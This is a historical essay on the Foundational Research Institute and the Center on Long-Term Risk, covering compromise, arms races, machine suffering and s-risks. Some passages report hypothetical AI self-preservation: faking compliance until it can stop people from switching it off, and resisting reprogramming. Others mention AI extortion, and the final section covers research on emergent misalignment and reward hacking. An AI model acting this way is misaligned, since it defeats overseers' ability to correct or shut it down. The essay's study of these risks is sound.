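The essay on compromise was among the first Tomasik wrote after the poll to name FRI. He says a conversation with Lucius Caviola, one of FRI's Swiss founders, inspired it, and he credits the AI researcher Carl Shulman with many of the ideas. Adrian Hutter, the Basel physicist who later co-wrote the German paper on AI, suggested an extension to the mathematics. If these acknowledgements were in the first version, the Swiss were influencing what Tomasik wrote about within weeks of FRI's founding.

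In Tomasik's main example, two movements compete to control the first general AI, and with it the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, while animal welfarists want to end suffering in the wild, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each.

The two sides can do better than fighting because they care most about different things. The ecologists may mind losing tigers much more than losing cockroaches, and the welfarists may be content to start with the animals that the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik supposed that a deal like this would be worth about 60 to each side. A slightly better deal, worth 70 to each, would leave both sides 20 better off than fighting, and neither would need to think that the other's values have any merit.

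Some conflicts leave no room for such a deal. If one group only wants paperclips and another only wants staples, every ton of steel one side gets is lost to the other, and getting half for certain is worth as much as a 50% chance of getting everything. Some groups would even prefer to fight. Suppose someone thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would then give her a quarter of the maximum value, but a 50% chance of getting all of it would be worth half. Tomasik thought such agents were rare.

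Compromise is particularly attractive for a small minority. Tomasik also considered a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. He assumed that if the welfarists get a value of *A*, the ecologists can get at most 100 − *A*²/100. He then used a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Under this rule, the welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists about 88, gains of 14 and 8.

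Under the same formulas, a minority with only a 1% chance of winning gets about 6, compared with the 1 it could expect from a fight. The majority still does slightly better than the 99 it could expect from fighting. People who prioritized preventing suffering were a very small minority in 2013, so this result understandably appealed to them. But it depends on the shape of the curve, and a majority that is 99% certain to win may not bother to negotiate.

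The hardest part is making sure both sides keep their promises. If one side gives up the race in return for the deal worth 70 to each, and there is a probability *q* that the other side breaks the deal and takes everything, the deal is worth only 70 × (1 − *q*) to the side that gave up. This is less than the 50 from fighting if *q* is above about 29%. With Tomasik's deal worth 60, the limit is about 17%. A winner who controls the first powerful AI would have little to fear from the losers, so the risk of betrayal could easily be higher than that.

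Tomasik acknowledged that markets and contracts work because peaceful societies enforce them, and that enforcement is much harder in the "wild west" of AI development. He placed some hope in repeated dealings, in which cheaters lose future cooperation. The final race may happen only once, but rivals will deal with each other many times before it. He also thought that the best time to divide up space would be before the first probes leave. Once different groups have settled distant galaxies, a single round of negotiation could take 110 million years, and no one could stop a galaxy's settlers from destroying the inspectors sent to them.

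Such bargains are rarer than one might expect. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities on opposite sides of the abortion or gun control debates could agree to give equal parts of their budgets to a cause they both support. Tomasik had never heard of an organisation that did this. He thought each side might overrate its own effectiveness, or refuse to admit that the other achieved more per dollar. It is doubtful that rivals in an AI race will agree on a complicated deal if charities in one country can't manage a simple one.

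Ord developed the idea in *Moral Trade* (2015). In his example, Victoria cares mainly about animals, while Paul doesn't think they matter morally. He becomes a vegetarian, and in return she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Both think the world is better as a result. Their bargain is easier to keep than Tomasik's because either of them can stop when the other does. Forethought's more recent *Convergence and Compromise* still treats trade between people who agree on only part of morality as one of the main hopes for a very good future.

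Tomasik called compromise one of the most important projects for people who want to reduce suffering. The only numerical estimate of its value is in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*. Its author calls the inputs "noisy and arbitrary" and asks readers not to compare the result with ordinary figures for charities. The case for promoting cooperation therefore rests on its usefulness in many different futures, and hardly at all on a calculation.

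### Avoiding an arms race

Tomasik applied these ideas most concretely to governments. He expected armies to take over AI research once they understood its importance, and thought the United States might confiscate a leading project from Google or Facebook. Countries would then race each other, most obviously the United States and China. In a race, countries are tempted to skimp on safety to finish first, and a hostile country is more likely to use AI as a weapon.

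To prevent this, Tomasik suggested better treaties and ways to verify them, stronger international institutions, more trade and democracy, and less nationalism. He pointed out that there would be no point in racing if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won.

Although Tomasik wrote in this essay that suffering could be reduced if everyone developed AI more slowly, someone who only wanted humanity to survive could agree with almost all of it. He considered this an advantage, since people with different values could work on cooperation together. He still suspected that direct research on AI safety, like MIRI's, had a higher expected value than work on international cooperation, which he recommended mainly to effective altruists who didn't want to fund MIRI.

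The essay also gives an example of a project that might backfire. A friend warned Tomasik that if he publicised the danger of a race, governments might take AI more seriously and start racing sooner. He replied that films had already made the idea of powerful AI familiar, that governments can't negotiate about a technology they don't understand, and that an early start would leave time for talks before anyone fell far behind. These points are reasonable, but he couldn't measure either effect, and he considered promoting cooperation without giving the reason for it.

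Tomasik found limited encouragement in the history of arms control. He quoted the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who found in 1986 that no arms control agreement had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could develop at the time. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that international institutions could not verify a ban on AI weapons. But Tomasik could point to bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. AI would be harder to control than these because most of its uses are peaceful, and a computer designing weapons can look the same from outside as one designing medicines.

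He was right about the likely rivals. Twelve years later, the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the research organisation RAND commissioned *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on how competition over general AI, particularly between the United States and China, could affect international security. He was wrong, or at least early, to expect governments to take over the leading projects.

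### Can a learning program suffer?

Tomasik's paper of 2014 is about reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by reward and punishment. The program tries an action, receives a number as its reward, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring the highest total. He argued as follows:

1. Sentience comes in degrees, which depend on how many of the operations that matter for wellbeing a mind performs, and how complex they are.
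2. Reinforcement-learning programs perform simple versions of some important operations in animal brains.
3. Those operations are relevant to wellbeing.
4. So these programs deserve a very small amount of moral consideration, but more than none.

The second step has the best evidence. Many of these programs learn from a quantity called the prediction error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward the program has just received, *V*(*s*) is the total reward it predicted before acting, *V*(*s′*) is the total it predicts from its new situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a program predicted 10, receives nothing, and ends up in a situation from which it predicts 5. With γ at 0.99, the error is 0 + 4.95 − 10 = −5.05. The negative error means the result was worse than predicted, so the program becomes less likely to repeat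 what it did. Tomasik reports that neuroscientists have found that short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain follow almost the same formula.

However, dopamine is not pleasure. Once an animal has learned that a signal comes before food, its dopamine rises at the signal and not when it eats, although it presumably enjoys the eating. The closest match between brains and programs is therefore in learning, but we care more about feeling. Tomasik knew this and suggested that the reward *r* may be closer to enjoyment than the error is. But this is a guess, so the third step is much weaker than the second.

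The first step depends on his theory of consciousness. He believed that only physical processes exist, and that we call some of them "conscious" just as we call some arrangements of wood "tables". There is no exact point at which a plank with legs becomes a table, and he saw no reason to expect one for minds. Evolution seemed to support this view. If consciousness had appeared all at once, two completely unconscious parents must at some point have had a fully conscious child whose brain was almost the same as theirs.

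Tomasik found it implausible that consciousness appears suddenly as animals become more complex, the way gradually cooling water freezes at a particular temperature. His reason was that neuroscientists had not discovered any such jump between simpler and more complex animals. That is some evidence for a continuum, though it's hard to look for a jump in consciousness without knowing what consciousness is.

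Tomasik also went through the leading theories of the time. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when one part of the brain broadcasts it to the others. He described a robot with sensors for light, temperature and energy. It picks whichever reading is furthest from normal, sends it to the rest of its program, and stores it in a memory that it can report on. The robot fits a rough outline of the theory, and he concluded that it is marginally sentient, though most people would conclude instead that the outline leaves out something important.

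The theory least favourable to his argument was that consciousness depends on the biology of living brains. He left it out of his main list and dismissed it in a footnote as explaining one mystery with another. He may be right that it explains little, but that doesn't make it false.

Another objection is that our own brains contain parts at least as complex as these programs, and we don't notice them feeling anything. Tomasik answered that they may feel something without our noticing, just as one person can't feel another's pain. He cited a survey of German doctors who gave patients the sedative midazolam during endoscopies. Some patients moaned or screamed, but most remembered nothing afterwards. The survey is good evidence that people can suffer and later be unable to report it, but much weaker evidence about parts of a brain, since everyone agrees that a whole patient can feel pain.

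Even on his view, the programs of 2014 hardly mattered. He guessed that a fruit fly matters thousands of times more than a program each time it learns something, but that a computer learns thousands of times faster. The programs on a graduate student's laptop would then matter about as much as one of the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects. He was concerned about the future, when companies might run such programs in enormous numbers. He expected most of the harm to come from their ordinary operation and very little from cruel owners.

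It's also unclear whether such a program would be suffering or enjoying itself. Suppose a program lives for exactly ten steps and chooses a total reward of −3 over one of −5. If the programmer adds 10 to the reward at every step, the totals become 97 and 95, and the program makes the same choice. It would be strange if this turned its misery into happiness, so a minus sign can't be what makes an experience bad. Tomasik thought the difference might lie in whether a program is avoiding something or seeking it. He admitted that this is often unclear too, because a program that balances a pole is both seeking a balanced pole and avoiding a fallen one. This is a large gap in the theory for someone who gives suffering priority over happiness.

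### Is there a fact about what suffers?

In July 2017 Mike Johnson, who writes about consciousness, published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum called "Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach". According to Timelines, he objected to FRI's "Type-A materialism", the view that once we have explained everything a brain does, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. Tomasik went further in an essay on what he calls eliminativism and suggested that we stop dividing the world into conscious and unconscious things and look instead at what physical systems can do.

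This view creates a difficulty for an institute that exists to reduce suffering. If "suffering" has no exact meaning beyond what we choose to give it, two researchers could know everything about a program, disagree about whether it suffers, and both be right. It would be unclear what further research could discover. Many people are also much more certain that their pain is real than that any theory of the mind is correct, and they will reject a theory that seems to make pain partly a matter of definition.

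Tomasik's comparison with tables is a partial reply. The word "table" has unclear cases, but a dining table is clearly a table, and someone being tortured is clearly suffering. We can try to prevent the clear cases without settling the others. Research can also change our minds about unclear cases, for example by showing that an animal's brain handles injury much as ours does. But digital minds, which were new in FRI's work, are mostly unclear cases, so this reply helps least with them.

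He had already given another reply in the paper itself, three years before Johnson's post. He wrote that even someone who thinks a program either feels or doesn't should give some probability to the possibility that it does. This makes the case for caution depend less on his own theory, but it also makes the case rest on a chance of sentience rather than a degree of it. If a million programs each have a millionth of a person's sentience, together they matter as much as one person. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance that they are all fully sentient, they almost certainly don't matter at all. The expected value is the same, but anyone who distrusts tiny probabilities will accept the first argument and reject the second.

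The Center on Long-Term Risk now says that its practical priorities are "largely independent" of its views on consciousness, and that its essays on the subject don't necessarily represent a consensus. The claim of independence is plausible for the work on compromise and arms races, which is useful on almost any theory of mind. It's less plausible for the estimates of how much suffering there could be in the future. If only living brains can feel, simulations and subroutines can't suffer, and the spread of wild animals is the only one of Tomasik's three main possibilities that remains.

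## Why did artificial intelligence move to the centre?

FRI's founders set it up to research future suffering, so it worked on the far future from the start. Its emphasis within that subject changed. In April 2015 Tomasik still summarised his essay on astronomical suffering without mentioning AI, although an undated profile by GBS Schweiz already names AI as the technology he mainly studied.

The parent organisations changed more than FRI did. Their 2014 appeal to German readers covered poverty and farm animals but not AI. EAF published a 17-page discussion paper on AI on 12 November 2015, the same month it took over from the Swiss associations. An explanation that works for FRI in 2013 may therefore not work for the parent organisations in 2015, and vice versa.

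### The discussion paper of November 2015

Mannino and colleagues wrote *Künstliche Intelligenz* for politicians and the general public. Eight professors at German and Swiss universities, most of them computer scientists, endorsed its main points. The summary proposes six measures:

1. Promote a factual debate about AI, so that people drop their prejudices and concentrate on the most urgent safety questions.
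2. Update the law, and oblige companies that make AI to invest more in safety and reliability.
3. Find out whether the welfare state can cope with automation, and consider a basic income or a negative income tax.
4. Fund research on how to prevent the risks of AI.
5. Promote international research on the model of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to make an arms race less likely.
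6. Put research on AI that is likely to be able to suffer under the supervision of ethics committees.

Someone who had never thought about suffering machines could support the first five. The long-term danger the paper stresses most is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. An AI with almost any goal has reason to protect itself, keep its goal and acquire resources. If it expected people to switch it off, it might do what they wanted until it had found a way to stop them. The paper says one could reasonably rank the long-term risks of AI above those of global warming, and that even a low probability would justify expensive precautions.

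The paper gives less space to suffering. It says that a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at everything) with the wrong goals might cause more suffering than would ever have existed without it. For this it cites Tomasik's essay on astronomical suffering, the only one of his works among its 115 references. The chapter on machine consciousness is the last and shortest of the four main chapters.

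This emphasis is surprising for a group whose members gave priority to suffering, since a strict negative utilitarian would not regard extinction as the worst outcome. The six authors may have disagreed about ethics, and they may also have chosen arguments that their readers would accept, as Tomasik had recommended in his essays on cooperation. The fifth measure resembles his advice on arms races. Two of the authors, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, criticised the concept of existential risk itself ten months later, so the paper is probably a poor guide to what they considered most important.

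### Ethics committees for machines

The sixth measure covers self-improving AI with a brain-like architecture, if it is highly likely to be able to suffer. The paper compares its proposed committees to those that review animal experiments. The last of its nine more detailed recommendations goes further, including simulated organisms and calling on researchers to avoid or delay creating artificial beings that can suffer. Such beings might exist in huge numbers, and they would probably have no rights at first, because nobody would represent them in politics.

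The difference between the two versions matters. According to the paper, experts largely agree that a computer with hardware organised like a brain could be conscious, but they disagree about pure simulations. The paper's example of a simulation is the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which was trying to simulate a brain. The paper argues that if this virtual brain became conscious, it would be very wrong to make many copies of it depressed to study depression. Yet the sixth measure might not cover that experiment if officials considered suffering unlikely. Someone would also have to judge how likely suffering was before the committee got involved, although that is one of the hardest questions the committee would face.

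Animal advocacy influenced this part of the paper in at least two ways. The paper treats the protection of "humans and many nonhuman animals" as the standard for conscious machines, and cites an article by Peter Singer on speciesism in support. It also borrows an institution from animal protection, the committee for animal experiments. This is a moderate form of protection, since such committees can approve experiments that cause suffering. The group's later initiative for primates demanded rights, which are a much stronger form.

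However, there is another likely source for the concern about machines. Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher from Mainz among the authors, had written about the ethics of robots in 2012, and the paper takes its account of suffering from him. On this account a machine can suffer only if it meets four conditions:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself.
- It can represent frustrated preferences as part of that model.
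- It cannot recognise the model as a model, so that whatever happens in it feels real.

Metzinger's test is stricter than Tomasik's. Tomasik thought that simple learning programs already mattered a tiny bit, but they would fail Metzinger's test because they have no conscious model of themselves. EAF's first public statement on machine suffering used Metzinger's theory, although Tomasik, the group's own researcher, had one too.

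The authors mention neither factory farms nor wild animals. If the animal campaigns had led them to worry about machines, the farms would have been an obvious precedent to cite, though the authors may have left this precedent out to avoid putting off politicians. Animal advocacy explains why they chose committees as the remedy better than it explains why they thought machines could suffer, because Metzinger's work on robots would have been enough to persuade them of that.

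### The argument that AI would decide how much suffering there is

The group may have turned to AI because it found the case for doing so convincing. If so, the argument should appear in its writing from before it made AI a priority. Parts of it do, since Tomasik was writing about suffering subroutines, rogue AI and arms races by 2013. But the explicit case for putting AI first came in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, which Gloor wrote in November 2016, a year after the discussion paper. By then it was partly a defence of what the group was already doing. The argument may still have persuaded the group earlier, since people often act on a line of reasoning for years before anyone writes it out in full.

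Gloor mainly argues that an AI smarter than humans would probably be better than we are at preserving itself and its goals, so anyone who could influence those goals would have an unusually lasting effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a law protecting animals has a 2% chance of repeal each year. Its chance of surviving 100 years is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 years is about two in a billion. But if an AI with stable goals controlled the future, its concern for suffering, or its indifference, could last as long as the AI did.

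Mannino and colleagues had already explained why an AI's goals might be stable. For an AI whose goal is to protect hens, being reprogrammed to ignore them is as bad as being destroyed, so it has reason to resist. This is plausible for a system that plans ahead and understands its own goals, though whether people will build such systems is a separate question.

The argument is also strongest if a single AI ends up in control, since rivals could undo each other's work. Kaj Sotala, who later joined FRI, said on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* that he could not foresee many ways other than superintelligence for one power to control the world. He gave this as part of the reason he and Gloor had written about superintelligence.

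People who shared the group's values could still reject its conclusion. Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, also asked what would reduce the most suffering, but he answered Gloor point by point and concluded that altruists should do more basic research on priorities before settling on AI. He thought much of the talk about superintelligence confuses intelligence in the sense of cognitive ability, such as memory or skill at reasoning, with intelligence in the sense of the ability to achieve goals in general.

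The 2015 discussion paper is open to the same criticism. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many unfamiliar environments, but describes superintelligence in terms of creativity, common sense and social skill. The ability to achieve goals does not depend only on these skills. People today are probably not born much cleverer than people 10,000 years ago, but they can achieve far more because they have inherited tools, institutions and other people's knowledge. A machine that reasons better than any human might therefore still be weaker than a whole civilisation. However, it could copy itself and work much faster than we do, as the paper points out, and this would make up some of the difference.

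The argument explains why people who cared about suffering had a reason to study AI, but it can't by itself explain why this group found it convincing when Vinding did not. The podcast host asked Sotala whether FRI had made a related decision, to take up risks of extreme suffering, because others neglected them. Sotala replied that he wouldn't call the decision "necessarily an explicit result" of such considerations, though neglect was a factor. He was speaking in hindsight, and his account of the early years is second-hand because he was not among the founders.

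### The researchers' interests and training

If the researchers' backgrounds were decisive, they should have been interested in AI before they worked for the group, and the research should have used their skills. Tomasik fits the first part well because he worked on machine learning at Microsoft. But his training did not confine him to AI, as he was still giving interviews about wild animals in 2015.

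Tomasik fits the second part less well. Most of FRI's early research was philosophy and strategy, whereas an institute of machine-learning specialists might have designed safer algorithms. In the 2015 paper, Mannino and colleagues likewise discussed laws, committees and definitions of suffering, and referred readers to MIRI in Berkeley for technical work. Mannino and Metzinger were philosophers, and Adrian Hutter was a physicist. Tomasik's background made it easy for him to take AI seriously and to understand how learning programs work, but it had little effect on FRI's methods.

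FRI may also have chosen people because they already worked on AI. Sotala told the Future of Life Institute that he became interested in AI and existential risk at school, after reading a Wikipedia article about the technological singularity. He later did strategic research at MIRI and left when it moved towards mathematics, which was not his strength. FRI contacted him after he finished his master's degree, because it had noticed his writings. The discussion paper's references include a paper Sotala had co-written on the mistakes in famous predictions about AI, which supports this account. His interests cannot have caused FRI's turn to AI, because FRI approached him on account of them.

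Of the four explanations, the researchers' interests best account for FRI's first two years. The early staff was so small that one person could make a large difference. The Swiss founders had backgrounds in medicine, economics and psychology, and without Tomasik they might have set up an institute to study wild animals.

### The board's freedom over its money

A board with unrestricted money can pay for research that few donors ask for. This freedom could explain the turn to AI only if the board had it before the turn and used it for AI in particular.

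The dates don't fit this explanation. FRI was studying AI in 2013, but EAF's board could not have existed before the charter of July 2015, and Tomasik says he raised all of FRI's 2015 budget himself. The committees of the two older associations may have given him unrestricted money, but spending on FRI was still small. EAF published the discussion paper in November 2015, before the board distributed the large unrestricted donations of 2016.

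The accounts also list spending by project, not by research subject. In 2016 the board gave FRI half of the money it was free to allocate, and FRI could have spent it on research into insects or consciousness. The money therefore explains how FRI could grow and build up a reserve once its researchers had chosen AI, but not why they chose it. The board may well have been generous because it agreed with them, but that would leave its own view of AI unexplained.

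### Oxford, Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute

Researchers in Oxford and Berkeley had been writing about the dangers of AI for years before FRI existed. MIRI was founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Nick Bostrom directed, was founded in 2005. If these researchers led the group to turn to AI, we should find contacts with them, borrowed arguments, and a change in the group's work soon after the researchers' own work became well known.

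FRI had contact with people like Carl Shulman, and conversations with them might explain why it took an interest in AI. Shulman had written with Bostrom, and he supplied many of the ideas in Tomasik's 2013 essay on compromise. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* can't explain FRI's interest, because it came out a year after FRI began.

The timing fits much better for the parent organisations. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* lists the book and the founding of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston among the highlights of 2014, and an open letter on AI and a conference in Puerto Rico among those of 2015. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking also began to issue public warnings in 2014. Some of REG's donors gave money to MIRI in the spring of 2015, and EAF's paper followed in November. It opens by saying that many well-known scientists and entrepreneurs, including Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and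 Bill Gates, had stressed the urgency of the subject over the past year.

Mannino and colleagues also clearly borrow from Bostrom, and their chapter on superintelligence, read alone, could be taken for a German introduction to his work. They cite *Superintelligence* at least nine times, along with seven other works that he wrote alone or with others. They rely on the book for their comparison of brains with computers and for the survey in which most leading AI experts expected human-level AI by 2050. For further information, they refer readers to the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, FLI and EAF, but they do not mention FRI in the text.

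The sudden public attention to AI is the simplest explanation of why EAF addressed politicians about it in late 2015, since most of the group's public work until then had been about other causes. The attention made AI respectable enough for a young foundation to approach computer science professors about it. Some members already believed AI was important, as FRI had been studying it for two years, and they may have cited a famous book to support that existing belief.

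#### Was Kaj Sotala at FRI when he won his grant?

FLI's grants would be stronger evidence of outside influence if some of the money had gone to FRI. On 1 July 2015, FLI announced that it would give about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project to 37 research teams (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). One grant went to Sotala, whom Timelines places at FRI.

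Sotala's FRI affiliation probably dates from after the grant. The timeline relies on a profile, *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016), dated 30 September 2016. It describes him as a researcher at FRI but gives his old MIRI email address, so some of its details were out of date. The grant record, Future of Life Institute's *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning* (2023), lists him as "Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research". Theiss is an American non-profit through which independent scientists can hold grants. The record went online long after the award, but nobody would have had a reason to replace FRI with Theiss later.

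The rest of Sotala's career fits this too. Muehlhauser, then running MIRI, was already writing about Sotala's time there in the past tense when the paper on predictions appeared in 2014. Sotala says he then went back to his degree, and that FRI contacted him only after he graduated. He gives no dates, so he might have graduated before July 2015. He could also have worked for FRI while holding a grant through Theiss. Still, the earliest firm evidence of him at FRI is the profile of September 2016. A year later, Sotala and Gloor (2017) both gave FRI in Berlin as their address in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*.

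Even if he had been at FRI in 2015, FLI's money would explain very little about FRI. The grant was for only $20,000, and it paid for a study of whether AI could learn concepts the way humans do, so that it could understand human values. The project description does not mention suffering. The publicity around the grants may have mattered more, especially to EAF.

### The paper of September 2016

The clearest result of these influences is the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by Althaus and Gloor. The version now online was last edited in August 2019, recommends a 2017 paper by Sotala and Gloor, and uses the institute's present name. Its exact wording may therefore be later than 2016, but the main argument is probably original, since one footnote quotes a website as it stood on 9 September 2016.

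Althaus and Gloor call Bostrom's definition of existential risk "unfortunate" because it covers both human extinction and futures full of suffering, which many people would consider worse than extinction. They propose a separate category of suffering risks, or s-risks, for events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. The two categories overlap only partly. If something created 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, the happy beings would outnumber the unhappy ones by ten billion to one. Humanity would have fulfilled most of its potential, yet the suffering would be vastly greater than any in history.

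Althaus and Gloor compared efforts to prevent extinction to buying lottery tickets for the future. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on how much happiness one expects for each unit of suffering, and on how much more weight one gives to suffering. If a surviving humanity would produce 50 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness should still want humanity to survive, but for someone who gives it a hundred times the weight, survival would make things worse. Some leading effective altruists had privately estimated the ratio of happiness to suffering at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor thought this was far too optimistic, though they accepted that there would probably be more happiness than suffering if the two were weighted equally.

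AI has two roles in their argument. It could cause suffering because an AI that did not care about suffering would create minds that suffer whenever this helped it even slightly. These minds might be worker robots, parts of larger programs, or people in simulations of the past. A ruthless AI might also threaten to cause suffering to extort something from a more compassionate rival. However, AI is not part of the definition of an s-risk, and their argument also covers the risk of humans settling space with bad values.

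The 2016 paper includes the examples from animal advocacy that were missing in 2015. It argues that good intentions are not enough, because technology led to factory farming even though most people would rather reduce suffering than increase it. Evolution produced an enormous amount of suffering among wild animals without any concern for their welfare, and an AI without compassion might do the same on a larger scale. Animal advocacy therefore helped make the case about AI, but the examples could have been found after the conclusion was reached.

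They also argue that people underestimate the total risk because each scenario sounds unlikely on its own. With invented numbers, if there were 20 independent scenarios, each with a 3% chance, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. But scenarios about AI are hardly independent. If all 20 required a superintelligence indifferent to suffering, and the chance of that was 10%, the total could not be more than 10%, however many such scenarios one added. They admit in a footnote that an indifferent AI might also create happy minds by accident, but reply that anyone who gives suffering somewhat more weight than happiness should still expect more harm than benefit.

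AI is also a place to intervene. A very good future would require people to get almost everything right, but avoiding a few kinds of disaster might be enough to prevent the worst futures. Althaus and Gloor therefore recommend "worst-case AI safety", trying to rule out the most terrible failures first. They advise people who want to reduce suffering to work on this alongside those who want humanity to survive, and not to oppose them. They don't describe any safeguard that an engineer could build, but they conclude that more research into strategies for preventing these failures would be especially valuable because hardly anyone had looked for them.

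## What happened to the organisations and their agenda after 2015?

In 2016 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) still campaigned for animals, raised money from poker players and recruited for the effective altruism movement. By the end of 2019 it had handed off or paused most of this work to focus on s-risks from AI. The foundation is now in liquidation. Its research institute has become a British charity that spends about a hundred times as much per year as it did in 2014.

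### Giving the projects away

Sentience Politics was the first to leave EAF, in 2017. It describes its purpose in almost the same words as EAF's charter, but adds antispeciesism. By the end of 2019 it had collected the 100,000 signatures needed for a national vote on banning animal products, domestic or imported, that fall short of organic standards. This was a far bigger demand than a daily vegan menu, but EAF wrote in *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020* that much of the groundwork dated from when the project still belonged to it.

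EAF's wild animal research project merged with a group called Utility Farm in January 2019 to form the independent Wild Animal Initiative. EAF had already handed its work on the German-speaking community to the Centre for Effective Altruism and to local groups. EAF later admitted that it could have done more to smooth that transition.

EAF kept two services for donors, but without much enthusiasm. Raising for Effective Giving (REG) raised about $5.2 million from poker players in 2018, but EAF decided not to expand it because raising money for others did not further its main priorities. EAF also forwarded about $2.5 million in tax-deductible gifts to other charities that year. It estimated that donors would have given all but $400,000 of this anyway, and that the net benefit after costs was $57,851. If the proportion was similar in 2014, only about CHF 80,000 of that year's CHF 495,000 in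 grants was extra money for charities, though gifts from new poker donors may have raised the share.

The narrowing was not quite complete. In 2019 EAF also reported that its ballot initiative had led the city of Zurich to raise its development budget from $3 million to $8 million a year and to consider evidence of effectiveness.

Adriano Mannino had left by then. He was still co-president of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) when the discussion paper on AI came out in November 2015, so he resigned after the founding period. EAF gave "strategic differences" as one reason but did not explain them, so we can only guess whether he objected to the growing emphasis on research. EAF wrote that it was still substantially uncertain about its strategic goals at the end of 2018.

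In 2019 EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to London to attract staff and be near other researchers there and in Oxford. It adopted the name Center on Long-Term Risk on 6 March 2020. It explained that "Foundational Research Institute" sounded grandiose for such a small group, that "institute" is a protected term in Britain, and that people could easily confuse EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

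The legal separation took longer. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) registered as a British charity on 7 July 2021. The Charity Commission's *Governance CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* lists its previous name as "Effective Altruism Foundation", so for a while it shared that name with the Swiss Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). CLR's operations moved to the British charity at the end of 2021, but EAF continued to collect donations for CLR, and supporting CLR was its largest programme in 2022. EAF entered formal liquidation on 16 December 2024 and, according to CLR, ceased operations in 2025.

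### What the institute works on now

Compromise has lasted best of the early themes. Tomasik wrote in 2013 about movements and countries competing to control AI, but by 2019 the institute was more worried about conflict between the AI systems themselves. EAF thought that threats by powerful AI systems against altruistic values might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Althaus and Gloor had raised this danger in their 2016 paper.

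One of CLR's two current research agendas is about "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how two sides bargain that leave both better off, whatever strategies they started with. Suppose two AI systems have to divide 100 units of resources. If both insist on 70, they fight, and the damage leaves each with 10. They could agree beforehand to settle any such clash in a less destructive way that leaves each with 25. As long as neither changes its demands, the agreement can't leave either worse off.

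But the agreement may change what the systems demand. Suppose one system expects the other to give in 60% of the time. If a clash leaves it with 10, insisting on 70 is worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10 = 46, so it would rather accept an equal split of 50. If the agreement raises the payoff from a clash to 25, insisting is worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 25 = 52, and the system has a reason to demand more than an equal split. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this incentive among three obstacles in a 2026 post. Tomasik worried mainly that parties to a bargain would cheat, but this incentive can lead to more frequent clashes even when both parties are perfectly honest.

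CLR also studies bargains between agents who can never meet. If distant civilisations reason much as we do, our decision to respect their values is some evidence that they will respect ours. The *Center on Long-Term Risk 2023 Fundraiser* presents this as a reason to make AI systems cooperate well with agents whose values differ from their own. Unlike Tomasik's deals, these bargains don't need anyone to enforce them. They depend only on the two sides thinking alike, which is even harder to check.

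The other agenda is new. It concerns the "personas" of large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, and in particular traits such as spite and sadism. If developers train a model further on a narrow set of bad examples, it can become malicious in general, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR collaborated on the original paper about this and then helped to show two further things:

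- Examples of a model exploiting flaws in the way it is scored can have the same effect.
- The effect can occur even if the training examples contain no bad behaviour at all.

CLR also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple remedy that adds an instruction to the training examples to steer what the model learns from them. CLR tested whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful, but had not published this research by the end of 2025.

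These are experiments, whereas nearly all of FRI's early work was argument. The subject has changed too. In 2014 Tomasik asked whether a learning program could suffer, and he expected cruelty to cause little of the harm to such programs. Half of CLR's agendas now aim to prevent cruelty in the machines themselves rather than in their owners.

CLR's third line of work, "strategic readiness", goes back to Tomasik's doubts about whether FRI would do more good than harm. CLR's researchers try to work out when a measure against s-risks is likely to help and how it might backfire. Much of this work is not public. CLR planned to hire someone for it in 2026, so these questions are still open.

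Several early subjects now get less attention. In 2019 EAF left rights for sentient digital minds, conflict between great powers and the governance of space out of its research agenda, though it called them very important. CLR's two current agendas don't cover them either. Tomasik addressed his advice on arms races largely to governments, whereas CLR is drafting proposals for AI companies. The reason given in *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025) is that many promising technical measures depend on AI companies, safety researchers and public AI safety institutes.

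Digital sentience is no longer a main research subject, but it remains an assumption. When a reader asked whether the s-risks EAF had in mind mostly involved artificial sentience, EAF said yes.

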